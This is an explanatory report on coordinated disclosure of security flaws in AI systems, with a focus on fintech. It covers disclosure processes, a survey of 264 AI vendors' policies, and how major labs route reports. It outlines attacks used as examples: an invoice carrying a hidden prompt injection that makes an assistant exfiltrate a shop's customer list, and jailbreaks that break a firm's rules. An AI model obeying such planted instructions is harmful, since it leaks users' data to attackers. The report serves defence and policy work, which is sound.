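# Coordinated disclosure and public reporting of security flaws in AI systems, especially in financial technology

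## How vulnerability disclosure works and where AI systems differ

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to break a system's security. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the firm that can fix it, agrees with the firm on a time for the fix, and then publishes the finding. The practice comes from ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between researchers and software makers since 1988, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) sums up what its staff learned.

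Banks and payment firms now offer customers assistants that run on language models, and researchers report weaknesses in these assistants too. The usual disclosure process works unchanged for some of those reports. For others, mainly those about a model's answers, it is hard to say when a firm has confirmed the problem, when it has fixed it, or which version of the product had it.

### One vulnerability from report to publication

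Suppose a small company sells an accounting program that customers install on their own servers. In version 4.2, the link in a password-reset e-mail still works after the customer has used it, so anyone who later gets access to that e-mail can take over the account. A researcher discovers the flaw in her own copy of the program.

Someone who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. The company can make that easy with security.txt, a short file at a standard address on its website. The file gives contact details and a link to the company's disclosure policy, in a format people and programs can read. A disclosure policy is a firm's public statement of how to report vulnerabilities, what it accepts and what reporters may expect. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires US federal civilian agencies to publish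 one. CISA was concerned that an agency without a policy turns away people who would help it. A reporter who finds no authorised channel may fall back on her own social network.

The researcher sends a summary, a minimal demonstration and an estimate of the damage. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by CISA and four other agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, describes what the company should do next. The company should acknowledge the report within a set time, for instance two to three business days, and keep it out of the ordinary customer support queue, where staff might undervalue it or disclose it by accident. Staff then triage the report by checking that the old link works, judging how much harm it could do and ranking the report against everything else waiting for a fix. The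 agencies warn against assuming that customers have already protected themselves, so the company should not lower the problem's ranking because it assumes its customers' mailboxes are secure.

Remediation means removing a vulnerability or limiting its effect, then checking that the fix worked. Here the developers make each link expire on first use. They also search the program for other links with the same fault, because CISA asks developers to look for the whole class of error as well as the reported instance. If the patch will take a while, a setting that turns off password resets by e-mail may be enough in the meantime. The company sends the new version to the researcher, who tries her old link again and confirms that it no longer works.

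The vulnerability then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Only certain organisations can issue these numbers. Many are software makers that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. Companies that can't issue numbers have to ask an organisation that can. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC will assign the number in a case it is coordinating if no affected firm can or will.

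Finally, the company and the researcher agree on a date, and the company publishes an advisory. CISA says the advisory should describe the vulnerability and its root cause, the affected versions, the severity, any known exploitation, the fix and the workarounds. It should also credit the researcher if she agrees. Customers still have to install the patch. This is one reason the agencies object to the "silent fix", where a company repairs a vulnerability but leaves it out of the release notes, because far fewer customers install an update when nobody has told them why they need it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* therefore treats deployment as a separate phase, and the release of a patch or a publication as only an event along the way.

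Two international standards address how vendors handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018), which the standards bodies confirmed as current in 2024, covers disclosing vulnerabilities to users. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers processing and remediating reported vulnerabilities within the firm.

### What each side gains, and why there is a deadline

The company in the example learns of a weakness before most attackers do and gets time to repair it. Its customers hear about the problem when they can act on it. The researcher gets credit, and sometimes money through a bug bounty, a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. She may also get a safe harbour, the firm's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. This matters because testing someone else's system can fall under anti-hacking laws, but the promise binds only the firm that makes it. In CISA's sample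 wording, the firm treats good-faith research as authorised and agrees to make that authorisation known if a third party sues the researcher.

She could have published everything on the first day, as some researchers do, often with working attack code. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains that they do this so users can learn the full extent of the problem and demand action, and so other researchers can confirm the finding independently. But it leaves customers exposed to an attack that anyone can copy, with no patch to install. Partial disclosure is meant to reduce that risk by warning users while withholding the technical detail.

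She could also have said nothing, or the company could have told only its own customers, in the hope that attackers would never notice. It is hard to establish whether silence works because, as CERT/CC concedes, data on the outcomes are scarce, since vulnerabilities that nobody discloses go unobserved. Practitioners argue against silence more from experience than from measurement. They reason that if one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can too. In CERT/CC's experience, researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a vulnerability also often feel that they have to go public to force the vendor to act. By that reasoning, a general policy of silence would lead to more sudden publication.

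An embargo is the period in which the reporter and the firm keep a finding private. Without an end date, a firm could postpone the repair indefinitely with little harm to itself while every customer stayed exposed. CERT/CC therefore publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Its staff consider 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubt that a shorter period would help. They publish earlier if attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Many researchers allow 90 days instead, though this figure is now disputed as AI speeds up the discovery of bugs. CISA and its partners do not specify a length and leave the two sides to negotiate it. They warn that a long embargo does not guarantee safety and that each additional party that knows of the flaw makes a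 leak more likely.

If a vendor never answers, a coordinator, an organisation that mediates between reporter and vendor, can take over the case. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC tries to reach the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt. If it hears nothing, it tries to warn other firms that build on the product, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. Coordinators also help when one weakness affects many products. CISA does similar work, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* now lists artificial intelligence among the products it covers, alongside medical devices and industrial control systems.

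### From vulnerabilities to flaws

An assistant can do harm without anyone breaking its security, by being wrong or by treating one group of customers worse than another. "Vulnerability" is too narrow a word for this, and the usual alternative is "flaw". People at CERT/CC were already using that term in the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), which discussed what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) later formally defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design", and proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", a process modelled on the one for software.

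Cattell and colleagues define a flaw in terms of what the maker has written about the model, usually in a model card, which describes the model's purpose and limits. If the maker has written little, few problems count as flaws, and Cattell and colleagues found one well-known model's card too sparse for the process to work. A broader definition suits financial services better. Under it, a flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaches a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anyone attacks the system. The policy can be the bank's own, regardless of what the model's maker promised. This definition covers every vulnerability in an AI system, as well as many problems that are not vulnerabilities.

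A hypothetical payment firm serves small shops. It runs a programming interface (API) that lets a shop's software fetch the shop's records, and an AI assistant that answers shopkeepers' questions.

**An interface flaw.** Each shop has a secret key for the API. The firm's server checks that a key is genuine but not that it belongs to the account in the request, so a bakery can use its key to read a florist's sales records. The flaw does not involve a model. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024), an earlier version of the same proposal, calls reports of such flaws "infrastructure reports" and would handle them through the ordinary disclosure process for software.

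**A data-handling flaw.** The assistant can read the invoices that suppliers send to a shop, and it can open web addresses. A dishonest supplier hides text in an invoice, addressed to the model and invisible to the shopkeeper. When the shopkeeper asks for a summary of the week's invoices, the assistant also sends her customer list to a server that the supplier controls. This unauthorised sending of data out of a system is called exfiltration. The method is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data that an AI system reads change what it does. It works because a language model receives the firm's standing instructions, the user's question and the invoice as one stretch of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from other content. The severity depends on what the system can access and where it can send data. A chatbot that can reach nothing private and send nothing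 out poses little risk, whereas Cattell and colleagues single out systems with access to e-mail or calendars as the ones where proper disclosure is crucial. Cattell and Ghosh contrast this with the classic memory errors of conventional software, which are a concern wherever they occur.

A **behaviour flaw** can appear without an attack, as when a shopkeeper asks how long a customer has to dispute a card payment and the assistant gives her a period that is far too short. A user can also cause one deliberately, for example by wording his questions so that the assistant recommends particular investments, which the firm has forbidden it to do. An input that gets a model to break its own rules in this way is called a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection because both work through text. The difference is that the user of a jailbreak wants the rule broken, while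 the user in an indirect injection is usually the victim of an attacker who wrote a document the assistant reads.

Firms and coordinators disagree on whether jailbreaks belong in a security process. CERT/CC issued a numbered vulnerability note, as it does for software, titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). AI vendors are more reluctant. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) surveyed 264 vendors and found jailbreaks in scope much less often than prompt injection.

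### Reproducing, fixing, and naming the version

The accounting company could confirm its bug by clicking an old link, fix it by changing some code, and write "version 4.2" in the advisory. At the payment firm, what each of these steps involves depends on the flaw.

| | To reproduce it | To fix it | The affected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface flaw | Send the same request from two test accounts; the wrong records come back every time | Add the missing ownership check to the server | Every release of the API from the one that introduced the error to the one that removed it |
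| Data-handling flaw | Give the assistant the same invoice repeatedly and watch whether data leaves | Block the route out or the access to the data; training the model to resist only lowers the odds | The assistant's release, its tools and permissions, and the model behind it |
| Behaviour flaw | Ask many times and count how often the bad answer appears | Retrain the model, filter its output, rewrite its instructions or narrow its task, then count again | The model as it stood on a given date, with the instructions and reference documents it had that day |

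The number of tries matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong dispute period in one try out of twenty. If tries are independent, the chance of seeing a fault with probability *p* at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An engineer who asks ten times will see nothing wrong about 60% of the time, and may close a true report in good faith. She needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. The retest takes even more tries. Three hundred correct answers in a row rule out only error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If ten thousand shopkeepers ask the question each month, about a hundred could still get a wrong answer.

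A disclosure policy written for ordinary software can hinder this kind of testing. CISA and its partners list "repeatedly accessing the system" among the activities that a firm may want to prohibit. A payment firm that copied the phrase into its policy without qualification could put the researcher's 59 tries outside its safe harbour.

Even a confirmed error may not amount to a flaw, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it let one message through is nearly worthless, and thousands of such reports may change little, but a report of an easy method for getting any message through is valuable. Some outputs are so bad that a single instance is enough. In cases between these extremes, the reporter and the vendor can argue about statistics. The reporter may have picked out the worst examples, and the vendor,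 which alone holds the full data, can reject a sound report on grounds that no outsider can check. Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel hear such disputes and see the vendor's data in confidence.

A flaw in a model can seldom be fixed by correcting a line of code. Cattell and colleagues mention retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, all of which take time. A repair may not last, since a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. Cattell and colleagues would keep the examples from each accepted report and run them again at intervals, whereas ordinary disclosure involves a single retest. Some weaknesses belong to a whole type of model, and Cattell and Ghosh thought in 2024 that some of these might be impossible to solve with current technology. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has found that firms' plans for handling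 security incidents also suit AI systems poorly, because they assume deterministic behaviour and vulnerabilities that a patch can remove.

Some model weaknesses, however, can be addressed by changing the software around the model. The e-mail security firm Proofpoint had a filter that returned its exact scores to anyone who sent a message, and an attacker could use those scores to build a working copy of the model with far less effort than by guesswork. The finding received a CVE identifier, the first for an issue caused by a machine-learning model, according to Cattell and Ghosh. Proofpoint responded by returning less information. Similarly, if the payment firm in the invoice attack stops its assistant from opening unknown addresses, hidden text can still mislead the model, but the customer list can no longer leak by that route.

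The affected version is hard to identify, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Users of any hosted service see only the version the firm is running that day. Cattell and colleagues observe that when the firm changes it, the old behaviour is gone and nobody outside can reproduce the problem. This is one reason CVE identifiers for hosted services have been rare. Hosting does let the firm repair the service for nearly all customers at once, without waiting for them to install anything. But AI models make problems even harder to reproduce, because an update meant to improve one kind of answer can alter others that nobody was checking. It helps if a researcher who reports a behaviour flaw keeps the full conversation, the date and time, and whatever model name the product displayed, because six months later there may be no other evidence.

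Coordinated disclosure can still work for model behaviour. In 2023 researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output pieces of its training data. They privately told its maker, OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing, which Cattell and colleagues describe as standard practice. That case involved only one product, and it was obvious which firm to tell.

### Several firms, one flaw

The payment firm is a deployer, a firm that builds a model into a product. It probably gets the model from a model provider, the firm that makes it. A third company's software may connect the model to invoices and web addresses. A researcher who finds the invoice attack could reasonably report it to any of them. The payment firm can restrict what its assistant may send. The provider can train the model to resist hidden instructions, which would also help every other deployer. Each can also reasonably argue that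 the other should act. The researcher risks legal action from both, since a safe harbour from the payment firm does not bind the provider whose servers run the model.

CERT/CC faced an extreme version of this with a weakness in all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Someone can alter an input slightly and make such a classifier mislabel it. CERT/CC asked whom it should coordinate with, since the people who devised gradient descent had deployed nothing and there was no list of the products that relied on it. Ordinary disclosure assumes that a product's vendor is best placed to repair it, and CERT/CC doubts that this holds for at least some AI problems. One response is FLARE-AI, a common form for reporting a flaw to every firm it affects. It can pass reports on to CERT/CC,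 according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

If no firm can fix a flaw soon, the only advice left to give customers is to stop using the product. CERT/CC recalls that it caused controversy in 2004 by telling people to use a different web browser, and asks readers to imagine the advice "use a different bank".

A shopkeeper would need a public record to find out whether the payment firm had ever had such flaws and what it did about them. One name for such a record is a "transparency portal". The term has no settled meaning, but a workable definition is a public page where a firm or public body lists security findings with their dates and status. CISA's list of what an advisory should contain could nearly serve as a template for a single entry. However, the list was not written for AI, and it includes affected versions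 and remediation, which a firm with a behaviour flaw may be unable to specify.

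## What 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies accept

A firm has to accept a report before it can record the finding. The broadest evidence about what reports AI firms accept comes from the survey of 264 AI vendors mentioned earlier, by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh. The study has two titles, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. It appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026 under the second title, which quotes one of Google's reasons for keeping some reports out of its ordinary bug bounty.

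As of August 2025, 96 of the 264 firms (36%) had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities of any kind. Only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI.

### How the study worked

Piao and colleagues took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research company whose customers consult the lists when deciding what to buy. They did not rely on firms' own descriptions because many firms advertise AI that they hardly use. The categories include model providers, code assistants, conversational AI platforms and data science platforms. A firm with several products counts once, under its most central category, so a company that makes both a model and a coding assistant counts as a model provider.

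For each firm, the researchers searched a database of security.txt files, three bug bounty platforms and the web, then checked the firm's own site. They found 168 policy documents and divided each into up to 15 standard elements, such as scope, safe harbour and promised response times. From the 48 policies that mentioned AI, they extracted 422 passages about it and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then coded the rest. The researchers used archived web pages and the platforms' change logs to trace the policies' history.

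They also checked whether the policies matched what goes wrong in practice and what researchers study. For failures in practice, they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that draws heavily on press reports. It held 1,130 incidents in December 2024, 320 of which involved vendors whose policies mentioned AI. For research, they took 359 papers on AI security from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and kept 260, dropping, for example, those that used AI to detect attacks on other systems.

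### Who has a channel

About 40% of the firms paid for valid reports through a bug bounty. Another 16% ran a disclosure programme that didn't pay, and 21 firms offered only an e-mail address or similar contact. The other 96 had no reporting channel, though about a quarter of them had a web page describing their security.

Model providers did much better than the rest. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, and 48% mentioned AI in their policies. At the other end, 68% of data science and machine learning platforms had no channel. Piao and colleagues find this a little less worrying because many of those products are harder for outsiders to reach than a public chatbot.

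Policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in other respects. Of these, 67% contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not mention AI, and 65% gave a time for responding to reports, compared with 31%. This is most likely because firms with experienced security teams write longer policies and update them more often. A researcher who cannot tell from a policy whether an AI finding counts usually has no promise of legal protection either.

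### What the percentages count

The easiest figures to misread are the shares of policies that put each type of AI problem in scope. These types include model extraction, which means copying or stealing a model; adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model err; and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
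|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the policies that take a position on that type of report, not of all 264 vendors or the 48 that mention AI. Eleven policies take a position on jailbreaks, and three of those accept reports of them, which gives 27%. The figure for prompt injection is 71%, but only ten policies accept these reports, which is under 4% of the 264 vendors.

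(For hallucination, the introduction to the study gives 17%. One in seven is 14%, and the higher figure probably comes from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions.)

The numbers are so small that one vendor changing its policy would move the acceptance rate for adversarial examples from 80% to 60%, or for jailbreaks from 27% to 36%. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. No vendor in the sample excludes reports about access to data or authorisation, while the bottom three rows together contain 14 acceptances and 26 exclusions.

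Some policies also accept a problem only under certain conditions. In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) accepted reports of attacks that extract a confidential model's exact architecture or weights, but not of attacks that produce an approximate copy. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote counts a certain AI problem only when the model's output changes the state of a victim's account or data. At a bank, that policy would cover an assistant that makes a payment on an attacker's instructions. Read literally, it would not cover the invoice attack described earlier, which leaks data but changes nothing.

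### Three positions

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* sorts the 264 firms into three profiles, which it calls proactive, silent and restrictive.

The 46 proactive vendors, many of them model providers, state clearly how they handle reports of AI problems. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, actively invite these reports. Their policies explain what qualifies, often with examples, and some offer test guides or a separate severity scale for AI. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to the lists in their existing policies, usually without explaining why some items are included and others excluded. The last eight do not treat AI problems as security vulnerabilities and direct people who report them to another address or form, with no reward. OpenAI was in this group at the time of the study, but OpenAI (2026) has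 since opened a separate bounty for abuse and safety risks that fall short of a security vulnerability, so the 2025 findings are out of date for at least one large vendor.

The silent vendors are the largest group, with 115 firms, many of which make applications built on generative AI. They accept vulnerability reports, but their policies don't mention AI. Of these, 49 host their policies on a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, where the reporting form now has categories for language-model weaknesses. A researcher can choose one of these categories and still not know whether the vendor considers the finding in scope. A vendor may still act on AI vulnerabilities that its policy doesn't mention. For example, the policy of Cursor, a coding tool, doesn't mention them, but Cursor has patched one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run arbitrary code.

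Of the 103 firms classed as "restrictive", 96 have no disclosure channel. The label is misleading for them, because nothing suggests that they object to AI reports in particular. They may be young companies that have not set up a process. Only seven firms have a policy that excludes AI reports. Tripadvisor makes attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the shopping site Skroutz excludes its chatbot. One of the seven is a bank, the Brazilian digital lender Nubank, which listed reports about applications based on language models as "temporarily out of scope".

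(The seven and the 46 make 53 firms, five more than the 48 whose policies mention AI. The two counts presumably rest on slightly different tests of what a mention is.)

### Rewards and changes over time

Thirty-three bounty programmes published enough for Piao and colleagues to see what they paid for AI findings. Twenty used the same price list as for any other vulnerability. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI findings than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI finding exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. Vendors that accept AI reports therefore do not generally pay badly for them, and the difficulty for a reporter is getting the finding accepted as a vulnerability.

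The first policy in the sample to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, which excluded the company's AI product in December 2018. Next was Asana, which makes project management software and added a note accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020. That date is uncertain because the study gives it as June in one place and March in another, and public discussion of prompt injection took off only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Changes later became more frequent, with seven companies revising their AI terms in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025.

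The researchers counted 205 changes across 46 vendors. More than half concerned scope, with about two additions for every exclusion. Vendors typically began by naming the products people could test, and later set rewards and defined individual attack types. If that pattern holds, some of today's silent vendors are at an earlier stage of the same process.

### Why vendors turn away reports about behaviour

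The policies' most common reason for exclusion, given in eight cases, was that the reporter could show no real effect on security. Seven policies called the behaviour expected; the travel site Skyscanner described some issues as acceptable behaviour from a language model. Five cited problems that nobody could reproduce reliably, four accepted a low risk to keep the product usable, and two said that no patch was possible. Google's policy adds that a jailbreak's effect stays within the user's own session and that a full fix may be infeasible.

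Google goes further than any of these by describing abuse risks as "inherent to product features". A model that writes persuasive letters on request will also write persuasive fraudulent ones, because the same ability produces both. A programme that paid for each bad output would never run out of outputs to pay for. Google therefore sends such reports to a separate channel. OpenAI's policy made a similar argument, that model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues conclude from this that vendors, by their own account, are selling products they cannot fix, at least not directly.

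The opposing view is that AI needs no special rules, because a flaw should be judged by which security property it breaks. If a customer's data leaks, the vendor should pay for the report and repair the leak, whether the attacker used a prompt injection or an SQL injection (inserting database commands into a web form). If no data leaked and nobody gained unauthorized access, there is no vulnerability on this view, however bad the output looks, just as the maker of a spell-checker isn't expected to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive letters. The policy of Hex, a data analysis platform, comes close to this approach, listing "AI security impacting customer data" among the things Hex wants people to test.

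Piao and colleagues think most vendors hold this second view, since 82% have no policy that specifically mentions AI. That is weak evidence, because the 82% includes the 96 firms with no policy at all, and having no policy doesn't show what a firm thinks one should cover. The table supports the point better, because policies accept AI reports most consistently when they describe the reports by what was broken, and least consistently when they describe them by a technique such as jailbreaking or a bad result such as harmful output.

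The two views often lead to the same decision. Under both, a jailbreak that affects only the user's own conversation would normally go somewhere other than the security team. They lead to different decisions on a finding like the invoice attack, where the weakness in the model may be permanent but the damage is an ordinary data leak. The security-property view is stronger here, because a permanent weakness in the model is a poor reason to refuse the report when the firm can still block the leak. A policy that excludes prompt injection by name, as four of the 14 do, therefore risks turning away some of the most serious reports the firm could get.

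However, the security-property view also misses some harms. Unlike a spell-checker, a payment firm's assistant may tell customers how long they have to dispute a card payment. If it gives the wrong period, a customer may lose money even though no security property has failed. The harm can also fall on people who don't use the product. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google does not pay for jailbreaks and argues that it probably should when they yield dangerous information.

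Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated reporting route and their own monitoring, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They do not ask vendors to include all of these problems in their bug bounties. They also describe a more hopeful view, that safeguards will improve if people keep attacking them, and see it as the thinking behind Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks (single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many questions). But this view reminds them of the old software industry habit that the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

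### Policies compared with incidents and research

Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors in the whole sample treated such content problems as in scope. Model theft and adversarial examples, which several large vendors discuss at length, accounted for under 10% of incidents.

The comparison is suggestive at best, and Piao and colleagues say this part of their work is less precise than the rest. Journalists can see a chatbot insulting someone but seldom learn of a data leak that a vendor quietly repaired, so a database built from news reports will undercount the problems that disclosure policies were written to catch. A large number of incidents also doesn't show that a bug bounty is the right way to deal with them.

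The evidence that policies came late is firmer. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample said it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks. However, vendors may have accepted these reports under general terms for years before mentioning them in their policies, and the study could not include private bounties or internal testing.

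A written policy also does not guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several makers of commercial language software that one invisible change to a text could manipulate their products. The researchers heard little back, and most of the makers had not fixed the problem at that time.

### How far this applies to banks and fintechs

The Gartner lists cover firms that sell AI products. A bank that licenses a model to run a chatbot on its website is a customer of those firms, so it usually won't be on the lists, though Nubank is. Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to smaller vendors that build on off-the-shelf AI components, and their preliminary look suggests that these vendors have not yet added AI to their policies. Most banks may well not have either, in which case the 18% would be too high for them. The 36% with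 no channel could be too high or too low for banks, since they are older and more heavily regulated than the typical AI start-up.

No one seems to have published a current count of disclosure policies among financial firms. The closest is from Rapid7 (2021), a security company that searched for the policies of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, in December 2020 and January 2021. It found a disclosure programme at 21 financial firms, or 23% of those on the list, compared with about 20% of all 500 companies. Rapid7 counted any programme it could find, however restrictive, and may have missed some that were hard to find. An older survey, in Javelin Strategy & Research's *Financial Institutions Becoming Comfortable with Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), asked staff instead of checking websites, and a third of them said their institution had a policy.

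Disclosure routes have become much more common at large companies since then, at least in Germany. For *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), Neef, Schlunke and Hennig checked the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. In 2023 half of them had a disclosure programme or a security.txt file. By January 2025, 37 did, though eight had only the file. The index includes six financial companies, among them Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and Allianz. The study gives no separate figure for these six, but at least three must have had a route, since only three companies in the whole index had none. Smaller banks and fintechs could be very different, and a security.txt file doesn't show whether a firm will accept a report on its chatbot.

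One of the eight companies that answered the researchers' questionnaire said that some of its outside suppliers had asked it to exclude their services from its bug bounty and wanted a long list of exceptions. If a bank bought its chatbot from a supplier with such an exception, the bank could have a good disclosure policy that did not cover the chatbot. Piao and colleagues recommend that a firm that builds on someone else's model either take reports and forward them to the model provider, or say which AI services it uses and direct researchers to the right policy.

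Some large banks still lack even a security contact address. In *The billion-dollar security.txt problem* (2026), the security firm Sansec says it found malicious code on an employee site of one of the largest US banks. The code was recording what visitors typed and put more than 200,000 people at risk. The bank had no security.txt file, public bounty or obvious security contact, so Sansec wrote to general addresses and tried LinkedIn while the code kept running for hours.

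When a bank has a programme, its terms can make publication difficult. Zürcher Kantonalbank, a Swiss bank, publishes a disclosure policy and runs a bounty. Participants in the bounty accept a duty of confidentiality that includes Swiss bank-client secrecy and covers both the vulnerability and the technique for exploiting it.

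## How the AI labs sort security bugs from model behaviour

A fintech that licenses a model depends on the model's maker to fix some of the flaws researchers find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each accept reports through several programmes, and all three exclude most complaints about a model's output from their main security bounties. The Edinburgh survey's figures date from August 2025, and the way the labs sort reports has changed since then. Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, and OpenAI began paying for reports of some safety problems in March 2026.

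Suppose a researcher finds three problems in a lab's own products. A request to the lab's interface returns another customer's data. A web page with hidden instructions makes the lab's assistant send a user's private files to a stranger. A cleverly worded question gets the model to break the lab's rules by explaining how to defeat a bank's identity checks. In late 2026 the labs would handle the reports roughly as follows.

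| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's data | Accepts it in the security bounty | Accepts it in the HackerOne bounty | Accepts it in the general or Cloud bounty |
| Hidden instructions that send data out | Accepts it in the safety bounty if the attack works at least half the time; may move it to the security bounty | Does not mention it in the bounty policy, but has paid for at least one report of prompt injection | Accepts it in the AI bounty |
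| Jailbreak that yields forbidden text | Refuses it in both public bounties; takes it through a feedback form | Redirects it to an e-mail address for model safety | Refuses it in the AI bounty; takes it through a separate channel |

### Another customer's data

Data leaks are easy to classify as security bugs. OpenAI directs any bug that gives users access to data or features beyond their permissions to its security bounty, although its safety bounty covers some related problems, such as ways to evade an account suspension. Anthropic's HackerOne bounty policy of May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Anthropic has closed its earlier disclosure programme to new reports and now directs them to this bounty. Google's general programme, which has run since 2010, covers in principle any of its web services that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability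 Reward Program Rules* apply the same test to Google Cloud, so they are more relevant to a company that builds its products there.

OpenAI recently raised its bug bounty rewards. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the API can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Some bonuses reward good reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could use it.

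Most payments are far smaller. Shortly after the safety bounty opened in March, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the security programme's average payout over three months was about $591. That average has probably gone up, since in November OpenAI raised the midpoints of its payout ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average.

The labs rate the severity of bugs in different ways. Under its 2024 security rules, OpenAI started from the bounty platform Bugcrowd's taxonomy, which assigns a priority to each common type of bug. It then adjusted the rating for likelihood and impact at its own discretion, and promised to explain any downgrade. Anthropic separates core from non-core products and treats a feature in beta as non-core for its first month. A fintech that adopts new features early may therefore be using them while researchers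 have less reason to test them.

OpenAI and Anthropic aim to acknowledge a report within three business days, but neither commits to a repair date. Anthropic promises "best efforts" to finish its investigation promptly, and OpenAI promised in its 2024 rules to remediate flaws "in a timely manner".

Both firms also offer researchers a safe harbour, with conditions that affect how they can demonstrate a leak. Anthropic decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and forbids researchers from attacking other people's accounts or keeping any data they access. OpenAI's 2024 rules required them to stop testing as soon as they encountered someone else's data, report it and delete their copies. The safest way for researchers to demonstrate a leak is to use two accounts of their own.

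### Hidden instructions that send data out

OpenAI handles indirect prompt injection mainly as a safety problem. Its safety bounty accepts cases where an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent (an assistant that can act for the user, for instance in a browser) and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

That threshold makes reports easy to check. If each try is independent, an engineer who repeats a qualifying attack five times has at least about a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. But the threshold also excludes attacks that would be worth using, such as one that works only one time in five. An attacker who places that attack on five pages that a victim's assistant reads has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once. Failures would matter even less to someone attacking thousands of users at once.

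The choice of programme also affects the reward. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety bounty pays up to $7,500, and only for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggested fixes. The usual maximum for a critical security bug in a core product is four times as high, although a leak of a customer's files does the same harm whichever team receives the report. A serious injection may still earn the higher sum, because OpenAI's two teams can move reports between the programmes and the 2024 security rules made an exception for model problems with a "directly verifiable security impact".

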